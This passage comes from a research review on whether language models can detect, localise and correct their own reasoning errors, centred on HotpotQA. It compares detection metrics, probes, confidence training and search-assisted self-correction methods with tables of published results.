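| Shinn and colleagues | No | Probably | No |
| Ozer and colleagues | No | Probably | No |
| Huang and colleagues, with the reference | No | Probably | No |
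| Huang and colleagues, without it | Yes | Probably | Yes, from memory |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Doubtful for GPT-3.5 | Yes, for the other models |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, for a negative result |

The survey makes the stronger claim that unrealistic methods can't answer any of its three questions. This seems right for claims about self-correction as a whole, but an experiment with oracle feedback can still measure correction separately from detection.

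Li and colleagues' first prompt told the model to answer with no explanation, so it couldn't reason in writing before it answered. By the survey's standard, a gain from reflection would have proved little, because written reasoning at the first attempt might have produced the same gain. Accuracy fell after reflection even though the weak first prompt should have made it easy to improve, which makes the negative result more convincing.

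## Can models tell that they are wrong, and where?

Small open models are close to guessing when researchers ask them directly whether their HotpotQA answers are right. The models' token probabilities and internal activations predict the same errors much better. Almost all the evidence on localisation (finding the step that went wrong) comes from other benchmarks.

### How detection is scored

Suppose a model answers 88 of 100 questions correctly and then judges each of its answers. If it judges all of them correct, 88% of its judgements are right, although it has detected no errors. If it instead flags nine of the 12 wrong answers and 14 of the right ones, it finds most of its errors, but only 83% of its judgements are right. Accuracy can therefore be higher for a model that never flags an answer than for one that finds most of its errors, and the score for never flagging an answer rises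 as the model answers more questions correctly.

An F1 score for flagged errors avoids this. In the second case, nine of the 23 flagged answers are wrong, so precision is 0.39. The model caught nine of the 12 errors, so recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.51, compared with 0 for the model that flags nothing.

*CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) used this score to evaluate how well 17 models judged a fixed set of answers written by eight models. The questions came from 15 datasets, including 300 questions from HotpotQA, but the main results are averaged across all 15. About 51.6% of the answers were wrong. Vicuna-13B flagged 22% of the answers as wrong when it gave only a verdict and 4.8% when it reasoned first.

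F1 has the opposite weakness, because a model can raise its score by flagging every answer as wrong. With 51.6% of answers wrong, flagging at random scores about 51 and flagging every answer scores about 68. Most of the models scored no higher than 68 with any prompt. The exceptions were GPT-4, which scored between 79 and 86 depending on the prompt, and GPT-3.5, which reached 70 with one prompt but 60 or less with the other two.

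Other tests use a confidence score instead of a verdict. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of how well these scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

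Calibration is a separate matter. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts *N* answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where *n*ₘ is the number of answers in group *m*. The Brier score is the average of (*q* − *c*)², where *q* is the stated confidence and *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both.

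A model that is right 88% of the time and states 88% confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. *CALIBER* (2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) report AUROC alongside ECE for this reason.

### Stated confidence on HotpotQA

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one gold paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked evidence. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so a confident guess costs nothing. Their method, RLCR, also has the model state its confidence, and the reward is

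*c* − (*q* − *c*)².

A wrong answer given with full confidence earns −1, while one given with zero confidence earns 0. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, and that reward is *p*². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that likelihood as its confidence.

On HotpotQA in the distractor setting, the results were:

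| Source of the confidence score | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before this training, asked | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| After ordinary training, asked | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Same model, average probability of the answer's tokens | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Same model, with a separate trained classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| After RLCR, asked | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

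The scores in the second row match those of a model that states 100% confidence in every answer. The trained model was wrong on 37% of the questions, so if it always stated 100% confidence, its ECE and Brier score would both be 0.37 and its AUROC would be 0.50. Accuracy was 23 points higher after ordinary training, but the model's stated confidence gave no information about which answers were wrong.

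RLCR's ECE of 0.03 does not show that it can detect its errors, since always reporting 62% confidence, which matches its accuracy, would give an ECE of zero. Its AUROC of 0.69 does show some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. That ability is modest, as its Brier score is 0.21, compared with about 0.24 for constant 62% confidence.

Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than RLCR did, without any training in confidence, but they were far too high. Damani and colleagues attribute the high probabilities to the model settling on an answer during its reasoning, which makes the final words nearly certain. They also graded by exact match, so the model trained with RLCR may have partly learned which phrasings the grader rejects.

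### Asking the model and reading its activations

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, compared ways of detecting errors in four open models with seven or eight billion parameters each. They tested the models on HotpotQA with and without documents. An answer generally counted as right if it contained the reference answer before any wrong alternative, so extra words were less likely to make a correct answer count as wrong than under exact match.

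In the simplest method, the model sees the question and its own answer and has to choose between "true" and "false". The score is the probability it gives to "true". A second method takes the lowest probability that the model gave to any token, a word or piece of a word, in the answer. The third uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activations at one point in the text and predicts whether the answer is right. Probes worked best at the words of the answer itself, for example at the last piece of "Malfunkshun" in a longer sentence. The AUROC scores were:

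| Model | Asked, no documents | Token probability, no documents | Probe, no documents | Asked, with documents | Token probability, with documents | Probe, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

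Asking the models whether they were wrong was close to useless for every model, with or without documents. The probe did best in both conditions, although without documents it sometimes only slightly outperformed token probability.

Detection was harder with documents, which is surprising because the model then has something to check against. The likely reason is that the closed-book probes were partly predicting which questions the model couldn't answer. When Orgad and colleagues placed the probe at the end of the question, before the model had written any answer, it scored 0.71 to 0.80 without documents but only 0.53 to 0.63 with them.

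A probe could get some of this performance by recognising the type of question. Suppose a fifth of the questions are comparisons, and a closed-book model gets 60% of those right but only 20% of the rest. A detector that used only the question type would have an AUROC of 0.66. The results with documents are better evidence that the activations carry information about the particular answer, because most of the signal appears only after the model has answered.

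Where the probe is placed matters a great deal. Damani and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the final layer of their trained model, and it had an AUROC of 0.55 on HotpotQA. Orgad and colleagues used validation data to choose the best layer for each token position, and middle to later layers often worked best. The models and training also differ, so the layer may not explain the whole gap.

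A model may be unable to correct its errors even when a probe can detect them. The probe is a separate program trained on up to 10,000 labelled answers. It shows that the model's activations contain information about errors, but intrinsic self-correction requires the model to act on that information. The probes also revealed no general signal of truth. A probe trained on one dataset rarely beat token probabilities on another, though there was some transfer between factual benchmarks such as HotpotQA and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

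Larger models may be better at judging their answers when asked, but HotpotQA provides little evidence of this. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4's self-ratings were equally high for right and wrong answers, but they don't make clear whether GPT-4 also wrote the answers. The prompt asked mainly how well the model understood the question, and a model can understand a question about Mother Love Bone and still name the wrong band. Asking directly about the answer would have been a fairer test of error detection.

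### Agreement between samples

Disagreement between a model's repeated answers to the same question may also be a sign of error. Li and colleagues suggest using it as a cue for reflection, but they didn't measure how well it detects errors on HotpotQA.

The main risk of treating agreement among a model's answers as evidence of correctness is that the model may repeat the same wrong answer. Orgad and colleagues drew 30 answers to each TriviaQA question from Mistral 7B Instruct. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and gave the right answer, "Blaenavon", once.

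On questions like this, where one wrong answer dominated but the right one appeared at least once, a majority vote scored 0% and a random pick 15%. The probe scored 53% when choosing among the 30 answers. Over all the TriviaQA questions, the probe scored 71%, compared with 67% for the majority vote and 63% for a single answer. So a probe can use the activations to pick out a right answer that the model seldom gives. Orgad and colleagues didn't run this experiment on HotpotQA, where repeating a first-hop error could also lead the model to give the same wrong answer many times.

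#### What imperfect detection would buy

Suppose a model answers 88 of 100 questions correctly and has an error detector with an AUROC of 0.75, about what the probes achieved with documents. If the detector's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 20% of the right answers also flags about 55% of the wrong ones. The model would then review about 18 right answers and six or seven wrong ones.

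For review of the flagged answers to raise accuracy, the fix rate has to be only 2.7 times the break rate, compared with 7.3 times if the model reviewed every answer. But most of the flagged answers are correct, and the model never reviews nearly half of its errors.

### Finding the wrong step

The best-known study of whether models can locate reasoning errors, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen et al., 2023), used its own dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, rather than HotpotQA. In this dataset, a model has to identify the first wrong step in a written solution. Models of the time generally struggled to do this, but once they were told where the mistake was, they could repair the solutions and gain accuracy. Tyen and colleagues concluded that finding mistakes is an important bottleneck for self-correction.

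Reasoning models have since made the first half of that result out of date on the same tasks. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, reran the benchmark. These are the percentages of mistakes that some of the models located correctly:

| Task | GPT-4 | Qwen3-30B Instruct | Qwen3-30B Thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets in the right order | 17.1 | 15.2 | 38.1 | 88.7 |
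| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 57.2 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 44.0 | 76.0 | 76.4 | 91.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 92.0 |
| Sorting words | 35.0 | 2.8 | 50.8 | 64.3 |

The two Qwen models are the same size, and the one trained to reason did better on every task, though by less than a point on two. OpenAI's o3 located most of the mistakes in all five tasks.

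It is uncertain how far this carries over to HotpotQA. In those tasks, a model can check every step against rules and facts given in the problem. In HotpotQA, a first-hop error such as naming Stone Gossard can leave every later step true, and a closed-book model may lack the fact needed to detect the error.

Von Recum and colleagues' main experiment has the same limitation. They altered a step partway through a model's own reasoning, for example by inserting a false mathematical fact, and let the model continue. The models usually recovered, often after writing a phrase of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check". But the test used only maths, science and logic problems that every model had already solved, so the models had the knowledge to contradict the planted error.

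In two newer methods, models locate errors in reasoning that a grader has already marked wrong, so they don't have to detect whether there is an error. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a model has to name the first faulty step in its own chain, without solving the problem again. The prompt specifies the step where the reasoning went wrong, even if the failure becomes visible only later. The paper compares the model's choice with an Opus model's choice on coding problems.

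*Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to find errors in other models' reasoning, giving it only the problem and the trace. A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, confirmed 42 of 48 sampled locations as real errors and accepted 33 of the 42 proposed repairs. This suggests that current models can often locate errors in other models' reasoning. However, the sample included only locations that GPT-6 Astra had flagged, so it doesn't measure how many errors were missed. The published account of this check doesn't mention HotpotQA.

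### A model's own errors and other people's

A model may overlook a mistake in its own answer that it would notice in a user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by putting the same error in both places. In one condition, a user asks for the sum of one and one and adds that the answer is three. In the other, the model continues a reply of its own that already begins with "The answer is 3".

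Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's).

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its accuracy falls when it has to correct its own error rather than a user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error but 40% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 50%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. The tests used simple questions and maths solutions, with further tests on logic and object tracking. HotpotQA wasn't among the reported datasets.

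Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In several common datasets for teaching models to follow instructions, the typical example contains no correction words, while examples written by reasoning models typically contain dozens. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76%.

Tsui's results for natural errors suggest that presenting the model's answer as someone else's would do little to improve HotpotQA reviews. When models were shown mistakes that they had made and left uncorrected, now attributed to a user, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models had already missed these errors once, whereas the planted errors were often obvious. The blind-spot measure also leaves out correct answers, so it doesn't show how often models would reject a correct answer because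 it was attributed to someone else.

### Scoring the abilities separately

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* defines detection, localisation and correction as separate tasks, but it scores only detection and correction, on GSM8K maths problems. Using each model's wrong answers, it reports:

| Model | Errors detected | Errors fixed without a hint | Errors fixed with a location hint |
|---|---|---|---|
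| DeepSeek Chat | 57% | 17% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82% | 27% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 29% | 13% |

Claude fixed more errors than it detected. A model asked to verify a solution may solve the problem again and reach a different answer without judging the first one wrong. GPT-3.5, by contrast, detected most of its errors but fixed about a quarter.

The detection column covers only wrong answers, so a model that labelled every solution incorrect would score 100%. Without knowing how often GPT-3.5 also labelled right answers incorrect, we can't tell whether its 82% reflects an ability to distinguish wrong answers from right ones or a tendency to label answers incorrect.

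The hints were the models' own guesses about where the error was, and nobody checked them against the true location, so they may have pointed GPT-3.5 and Claude to the wrong step. The paper concludes that hints hurt all three models, but it reports that DeepSeek fixed eight of 30 errors with a hint and five without one. These results don't contradict those of Tyen and colleagues, who gave their models the true location.

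*CriticBench* measures correction as well as critique. The supplied answers, most of which came from other models, were 48.4% accurate. GPT-4 raised this to 70.0% when it had to decide which answers to change, and to 74.8% when it revised only those known to be wrong. Perfect detection therefore added about five points, but the supplied answers still barely helped, since GPT-4 scored 74.3% when answering from scratch. These figures are again averages over 15 datasets.

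*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) measures both the share of wrong steps that a model flags and the share of its solutions that are right after it decides to correct itself. Measuring them separately distinguishes a model that seldom notices errors from one that notices them but repairs them badly. The tests are limited to maths and science problems.

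### Has anyone asked a model which hop failed?

A limited search of the preprint literature found no study that asked a model to identify which hop it got wrong on HotpotQA and then checked its reply against the supporting facts, though one may exist. Several papers come close but differ in who does the checking.

Yadav and colleagues had people label the hops. *PRISM* compares retrieved evidence with the gold evidence, and found that the system had retrieved everything it needed for about 37% of its mismatched HotpotQA answers. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, examine each hop on three benchmarks to separate passages the system never retrieved from passages it retrieved without extracting the needed fact. Failures to extract the fact made up nearly half of the deficiencies. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) has a model verify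 each HotpotQA hop against the paragraph the system cites rather than the marked sentences.

The closest result is probably from Pothuru, Setty and Vidra's planted-error experiment, where a language model named the corrupted hop in 49% of failed runs, but that model had the reference answer.

A test of whether models can locate their errors needs a baseline, just as a test of detection does. In Tang, Ng and Tung's study of three older systems, when a system got exactly one of the two sub-questions (hops) wrong, it was the second in 79% to 85% of cases. A model that always placed the error in the second hop would therefore have scored about 80% on those failures without examining its reasoning. Researchers could address this by reporting results for first-hop and second-hop errors separately, and by including correct answers so that the model can also reply that neither hop was wrong.

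## Does looking up evidence let models correct themselves?

Looking up evidence usually raises HotpotQA scores, but most of the improvement seems to come from the new information rather than from better criticism. The clearest gains from better criticism come from a separately trained checker.

If a closed-book model wrongly answers that Andrew Wood had been in Pearl Jam, it may repeat the mistake when it reviews its answer. With a search tool, it can check the answer against a sentence that names Wood as Malfunkshun's singer.

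Searching helps less with a first-hop error, such as choosing Stone Gossard, because the search results will confirm the model's statements about his career.

### Searching after answering

In *Verify-and-Edit* (2023), Zhao and colleagues had a model sample several chains of reasoning and accept an answer if most of them agreed on it. Otherwise, the model wrote questions to check its claims, looked for the answers in outside text, edited its reasoning and answered the original question again.

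Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, used Google to check every answer, including those the model was sure of. One of their examples asks which screenwriter with credits for "Evolution" co-wrote a film starring Nicolas Cage and Téa Leoni. The model works through it like this:

1. It answers "David Diamond" from memory, because he wrote "The Family Man".
2. It checks that the answer is plausible. The question asks for a name, and this is a name.
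3. It searches for the question and finds David Weissman's Wikipedia page, which credits Diamond, Weissman and Don Jakoby with the screenplay of "Evolution".
4. It searches for its own claim about "The Family Man" and finds that Diamond and Weissman wrote together.
5. It decides that the answer needs "major revision" and changes it to "David Weissman", which matches the reference.

Gou and colleagues present this as correcting an untruthful fact. But according to the model's search results, Diamond co-wrote both films, so the first answer was also right. The search led the model to the name that the grader counted as correct.

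The model can repeat this cycle up to three times. Gou and colleagues tested it on 500 HotpotQA questions with GPT-3.5 and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The scores are exact match:

| Method | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory, with reasoning | 33.7 | 32.7 |
| Then review without search | 34.9 | 33.1 |
| Then review with search | 38.7 | 40.3 |
| Then review with search, wrong answers only | 43.1 | 44.3 |
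| Search before answering (ReAct) | 34.9 | 39.1 |
| ReAct, then review with search | 37.3 | 37.9 |
| New attempts from memory, best one kept | 40.3 | 42.0 |

The second row measures the effect of the model's own criticism. The prompt stayed the same, but the model had to write the search results itself. GPT-3.5 gained 0.4 points, or two questions, compared with 7.6 points with real search results. Its F1 rose by 3.3 points without search, but the older model's F1 didn't change.

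#### Would searching first have worked as well?

CRITIC's first answer comes from memory, so part of its gain comes simply from access to Google. ReAct searches from the start, and with GPT-3.5 it scored only 1.2 points below CRITIC. Reviewing ReAct's answers with more searches then lowered its score by 1.2 points.

Other models did gain from reviewing ReAct's answers. The older OpenAI model improved by 2.4 points and Llama 2 70B by 7.6 points, from 29.3 to 36.9. But the review also gave them more search results to read, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of criticism from the effect of extra information either.

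The row with oracle feedback, where the model reviews only its wrong answers, has a similar problem. The last row also uses the reference answer, but only to pick the best of several new attempts made without search or criticism. For GPT-3.5, this method gained 9.3 points, compared with 11.6 for CRITIC with oracle feedback. For all three sizes of Llama 2, it scored higher than CRITIC with oracle feedback.

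The two rows for CRITIC with search also allow a rough estimate of how often review fixes wrong answers and spoils right ones. GPT-3.5 gained 11.6 points when it reviewed only its wrong answers, so it fixed about 17% of them. It gained four points less when it reviewed every answer, which suggests that it spoiled about 12% of its right answers, though some of the loss may be answers that it fixed in one round and spoiled in the next. At those rates, review helps only a model that gets less than about 58% of answers right beforehand. GPT-3.5 started well below that level, but current models given the documents start well above it.

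#### What the searches caught

Search made GPT-3.5 better at recognising its errors on HotpotQA. When Gou and colleagues asked the model whether its answers were true, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71. With their CRITIC method, which searches for evidence, the AUROC rose to 0.83. They counted an answer as right if its F1 was above 0.6.

However, agreement among 20 answers sampled from memory detected errors on this benchmark as well as searching did, with the same AUROC of 0.83. This supports the filter in *Verify-and-Edit*. Agreement can't supply a missing fact, though, so the model would still need to search to correct many of the errors.

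Gou and colleagues also read 100 HotpotQA cases and sorted the answers that the grader had marked wrong. Invented or misread facts made up 36% of these errors before review and 7% afterwards. Refusals rose from 2% to 12%, because the model sometimes found too little evidence to answer. In 10% of the errors after review, the model had changed a right answer to a wrong one.

Of the answers still marked wrong after review, 49% were acceptable, because they differed from the reference only in wording or because the reference was wrong or out of date. Before review, the figure was 29%. Exact match may therefore understate how much the searches helped.

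### Checking each hop before the next

The first hop determines what the model needs to look up for the second, so the timing of a check matters. *CheckRLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question asking when the director of "Slap Her... She's French" was born. A reasoning model named Jim Abrahams as the director and gave a birth date for him, but the director was Melanie Mayron.

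When a checker reviewed the finished reasoning, it corrected the name, but its searches had been about Abrahams. It therefore had no document with Mayron's birth date, and the final answer was "1965". When the checker intervened during the reasoning, it corrected the name before the second hop. The model then gave a wrong date for Mayron, which led the checker to search for her and find the correct date, 20 October 1952.

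CheckRLM works one paragraph at a time. A separate language model extracts the factual claims from the paragraph, searches for each claim and for the original question, and rewrites only the facts that conflict with the documents. The reasoning model then continues from the corrected text. With QwQ-32B as the reasoning model, the HotpotQA scores were:

| Method | F1 | EM |
|---|---|---|
| Reason from memory | 38.4 | 29.0 |
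| Search once at the start | 52.7 | 42.2 |
| Search-o1, which searches while reasoning | 62.0 | 49.2 |
| 14B checker, after reasoning | 46.7 | 35.8 |
| 14B checker, during reasoning | 61.6 | 48.6 |
| 70B checker, after reasoning | 58.8 | 47.0 |
| 70B checker, during reasoning | 66.3 | 52.6 |

With the larger checker, checking during the reasoning scored 7.5 F1 points higher than checking afterwards. With the smaller checker, the gap was 14.9 points, and checking afterwards scored lower than a single search before the reasoning. Checking afterwards can correct the first hop but leave the model without evidence for the second.

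CheckRLM compares less favourably with Search-o1, which lets the reasoning model look things up as it works and has no separate checker. CheckRLM beat Search-o1 by 4.3 points with a 70-billion-parameter checker, more than twice the size of the reasoning model, but did not beat it with a 14-billion-parameter checker. Further training raised the smaller checker's F1 to 63.2, just above Search-o1's. Some of CheckRLM's advantage may therefore come from the larger checker's ability to read documents.

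In an ablation, Xu and colleagues replaced the verification and correction stages with much simpler versions instead of removing them, because neither stage could work without the other. Simplifying verification cut F1 from 66.3 to 62.9 with the large checker and from 61.6 to 52.2 with the small one. Simplifying correction cut it by 1.4 points with the large checker and 3.6 with the small one.

They also used GPT-4o to identify the check at which the system corrected errors from each hop, but only on MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, another two-hop benchmark. Most corrections came at the first or second check. On MuSiQue, the system mostly corrected errors from later hops at the second to fourth checks. This suggests that it corrects errors soon after they appear, but the analysis leaves out errors that the checker missed.

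#### Scoring steps instead of rewriting them

A model can also avoid a bad first hop by trying several and dropping the weak ones. Chu, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral 7B to do this with a method called SiGIR, described in *Self-Critique Guided Iterative Reasoning for Multi-hop Question Answering*. The model writes a sub-question, retrieves documents for it and answers it. It then scores the documents and its reasoning, and rewrites the original question to leave only the part it hasn't solved.

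At each step the model samples several versions. The program adds the new scores to each version's running total:

new total = old total + retrieval score + reasoning score

The method keeps the versions with the highest total scores and, at the end, takes the answer from the best one. On the Mother Love Bone question, a version that chose Gossard would ideally get a low score and be dropped. The model never repairs that version, so the method would fail if every version chose Gossard.

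SiGIR reached an F1 of 63.1 on HotpotQA, where the model had to find its own evidence. A single search before answering gave 53.4, and the best earlier system in the comparison scored 60.0. Chu and colleagues then removed parts of the method:

| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 63.1 |
| Final answer picked at random from the surviving versions | 60.1 |
| No search over several versions, but scores still used | 60.9 |
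| No search over versions and no scores | 54.9 |

The scores clearly help, since removing them from the simpler version lowered performance by six points. But the scores cover documents as well as reasoning, so some of that benefit probably comes from choosing better evidence. Using them to pick the final answer added three points over a random choice among the versions that had passed the earlier rounds of scoring.

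Using a separate model to score the steps didn't help on HotpotQA. In the simpler version, F1 was 58.5 with a separate scoring model and 60.9 when one model both produced and scored the steps. So a model can learn to score its own steps usefully, although here it learned from examples that a larger model had helped produce.

### Keeping the evidence the same

To measure criticism alone, a researcher has to give the model the same evidence before and after the review. Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, did this with ten passages per question, including the gold ones. Five open models, with four to 14 billion parameters, answered 1,000 HotpotQA questions one step at a time. In one condition nothing checked the steps, in another the model checked its own, and in a third a trained verifier did. The averages were:

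| Who checks each step | EM | F1 | Accuracy, judged by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 51.1 | 68.3 | 85.5 |
| The same model | 55.0 | 70.6 | 83.7 |
| Trained verifier | 60.5 | 77.1 | 90.3 |

Self-checking raised exact match by 3.9 points but lowered judged accuracy by 1.8 points. It seems to have put more answers into the form that exact match requires while making slightly more answers wrong. Exact match therefore makes self-checking look better than it was, whereas in Li and colleagues' experiment it made reflection look worse than it was.

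The two judge models disagreed on whether self-checking helped Llama 3.1 8B, which the averages don't show. When the main judge, gpt-oss-120b, graded the outputs, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 83.8% with self-checking. When a second judge, Llama 3.3 70B, graded the same outputs, accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.0%. Both judges found that self-checking hurt the other four models and that the trained verifier helped all five.

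One of the paper's examples shows that a self-check can fail even when the evidence is available. The question is whether Missisa Lake and Lake Eden are in the same country. The model placed Lake Eden in New York, citing a passage about a town there called Eden, and approved this step when it checked its work. The trained verifier cited another passage, which places Lake Eden in Alberta, Canada.

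#### Why the trained verifier did better

Kwon and colleagues built the verifier from Qwen3 8B, one of the five models under test, rather than from a more powerful model. Qwen3 8B's HotpotQA accuracy was 87.4% with no checking, 84.4% when it checked its own steps, and 90.9% when the trained copy checked them. The difference between the two checkers came from about 11,500 training examples, most of them reasoning steps with planted errors, each labelled with the type of error, a diagnosis and advice on what to do next.

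Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on HotpotQA with only the advice (89.5%) than with only the diagnosis (83.6%). In the Lake Eden example, the verifier found the error and advised writing that the lake is in Alberta, so the other model only had to copy the correction.

The verifier was also trained on questions from the same three benchmarks used to test it, so it may have learned the usual form of their answers. That would help explain why exact match rose by 9.4 points but judged accuracy rose by only 4.8. Across the three benchmarks, 64% of the errors it reported were not false statements but repeated, irrelevant or otherwise unproductive steps.

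Newer models have less to gain from the verifier because they already answer most questions correctly. On 100 HotpotQA questions, the verifier raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 90% to 94% and left GPT-5.4 mini's at 93%. Self-checking lowered their accuracy to 86% and 87%, respectively. These samples are too small to establish the verifier's four-point gain, but the results show no sign that the newer models were better at checking themselves.

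In another SAFE experiment, Kwon and colleagues removed one gold passage from each question and trained the verifier to recognise the gap and write a search query. Three models answered 53% to 57% of 100 HotpotQA questions correctly without the missing passage, and 87% to 90% after a search with the verifier's query. The search raised accuracy by about 33 points, compared with about five points from checking steps when the models already had all the evidence.

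#### A model in dialogue with itself

*A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (Candussio, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Trieste, reports a more favourable result for self-checking. One model gives a first answer (the "thesis"), comments on whether it is correct (the "antithesis") and then decides on a final answer (the "synthesis"). It receives the relevant text at all three stages, so the review adds no new evidence.

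Candussio found that this pipeline beat both the model's standard answers and chain-of-thought prompting on multi-hop questions. The pipeline uses three passes and chain of thought uses only one, so the improvement could come from extra reasoning rather than from detecting errors. She also made the questions multiple choice so that differences in wording wouldn't make grading unreliable, but this format lets a model improve by ruling out options.

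### Is it still self-correction?

An obvious objection is that a model hasn't corrected itself if a search engine or a second model found the mistake. The objection applies to some of these systems more than others:

| System | What looks for the error | What changes the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| CRITIC | The same model, using search | The same model |
| Dialectic pipeline | The same model, using supplied text | The same model |
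| SiGIR | The same model, after training | A program drops low-scoring versions |
| SAFE | A separately trained verifier | The answering model, following advice |
| CheckRLM | A separate model, using search | The separate model |

The objection that an external tool detects the errors for the model is weak against CRITIC. The search engine returns text without judging the answer, so the model still has to choose a query, notice when the text conflicts with its answer, and decide which claim to change. This isn't intrinsic self-correction, however, because the model relies on retrieved evidence.

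CheckRLM is different because the reasoning model only continues from text that another model has rewritten, and does not find or fix the error itself. SAFE falls in between, since the answering model writes the new step but is often given the right fact. Both results are evidence that a system of models can correct errors, which may be all that a user needs. They provide little evidence about whether the answering model could have found those errors alone. When Kwon and colleagues tested this directly in SAFE, self-checking mostly did harm.

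SiGIR and SAFE suggest that models can learn to check reasoning, because small models did it well after training. Qwen3 8B could evidently judge steps much better than its self-checks suggested. A next experiment could give the answering model itself SAFE's training and test whether it still recognises errors in steps it has just written.

### Agents trained to search

Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train models that search as they reason. Search-R1 (2025) was trained on HotpotQA's training questions and on Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries. The model decides when to search and what to search for, and training rewards it if its final answer matches the reference.

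Such a reward doesn't require self-correction. An agent earns the same amount whether it finds Andrew Wood on the first search or first chooses Stone Gossard, notices that he is alive and starts again. Training could therefore raise the score by improving first attempts, without changing how often the agent repairs bad ones. The 2025 paper on ReSearch, a similar agent, describes self-correction as a behaviour that emerged in training, but the example it gives doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

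A researcher could measure how often agents correct themselves by recording which bridge entity the agent names before and after each search. A change from Gossard to Wood would count as a correction, and the reverse as a new error. The researcher would also need to count the runs in which the agent read a sentence that contradicted its choice but didn't change it.
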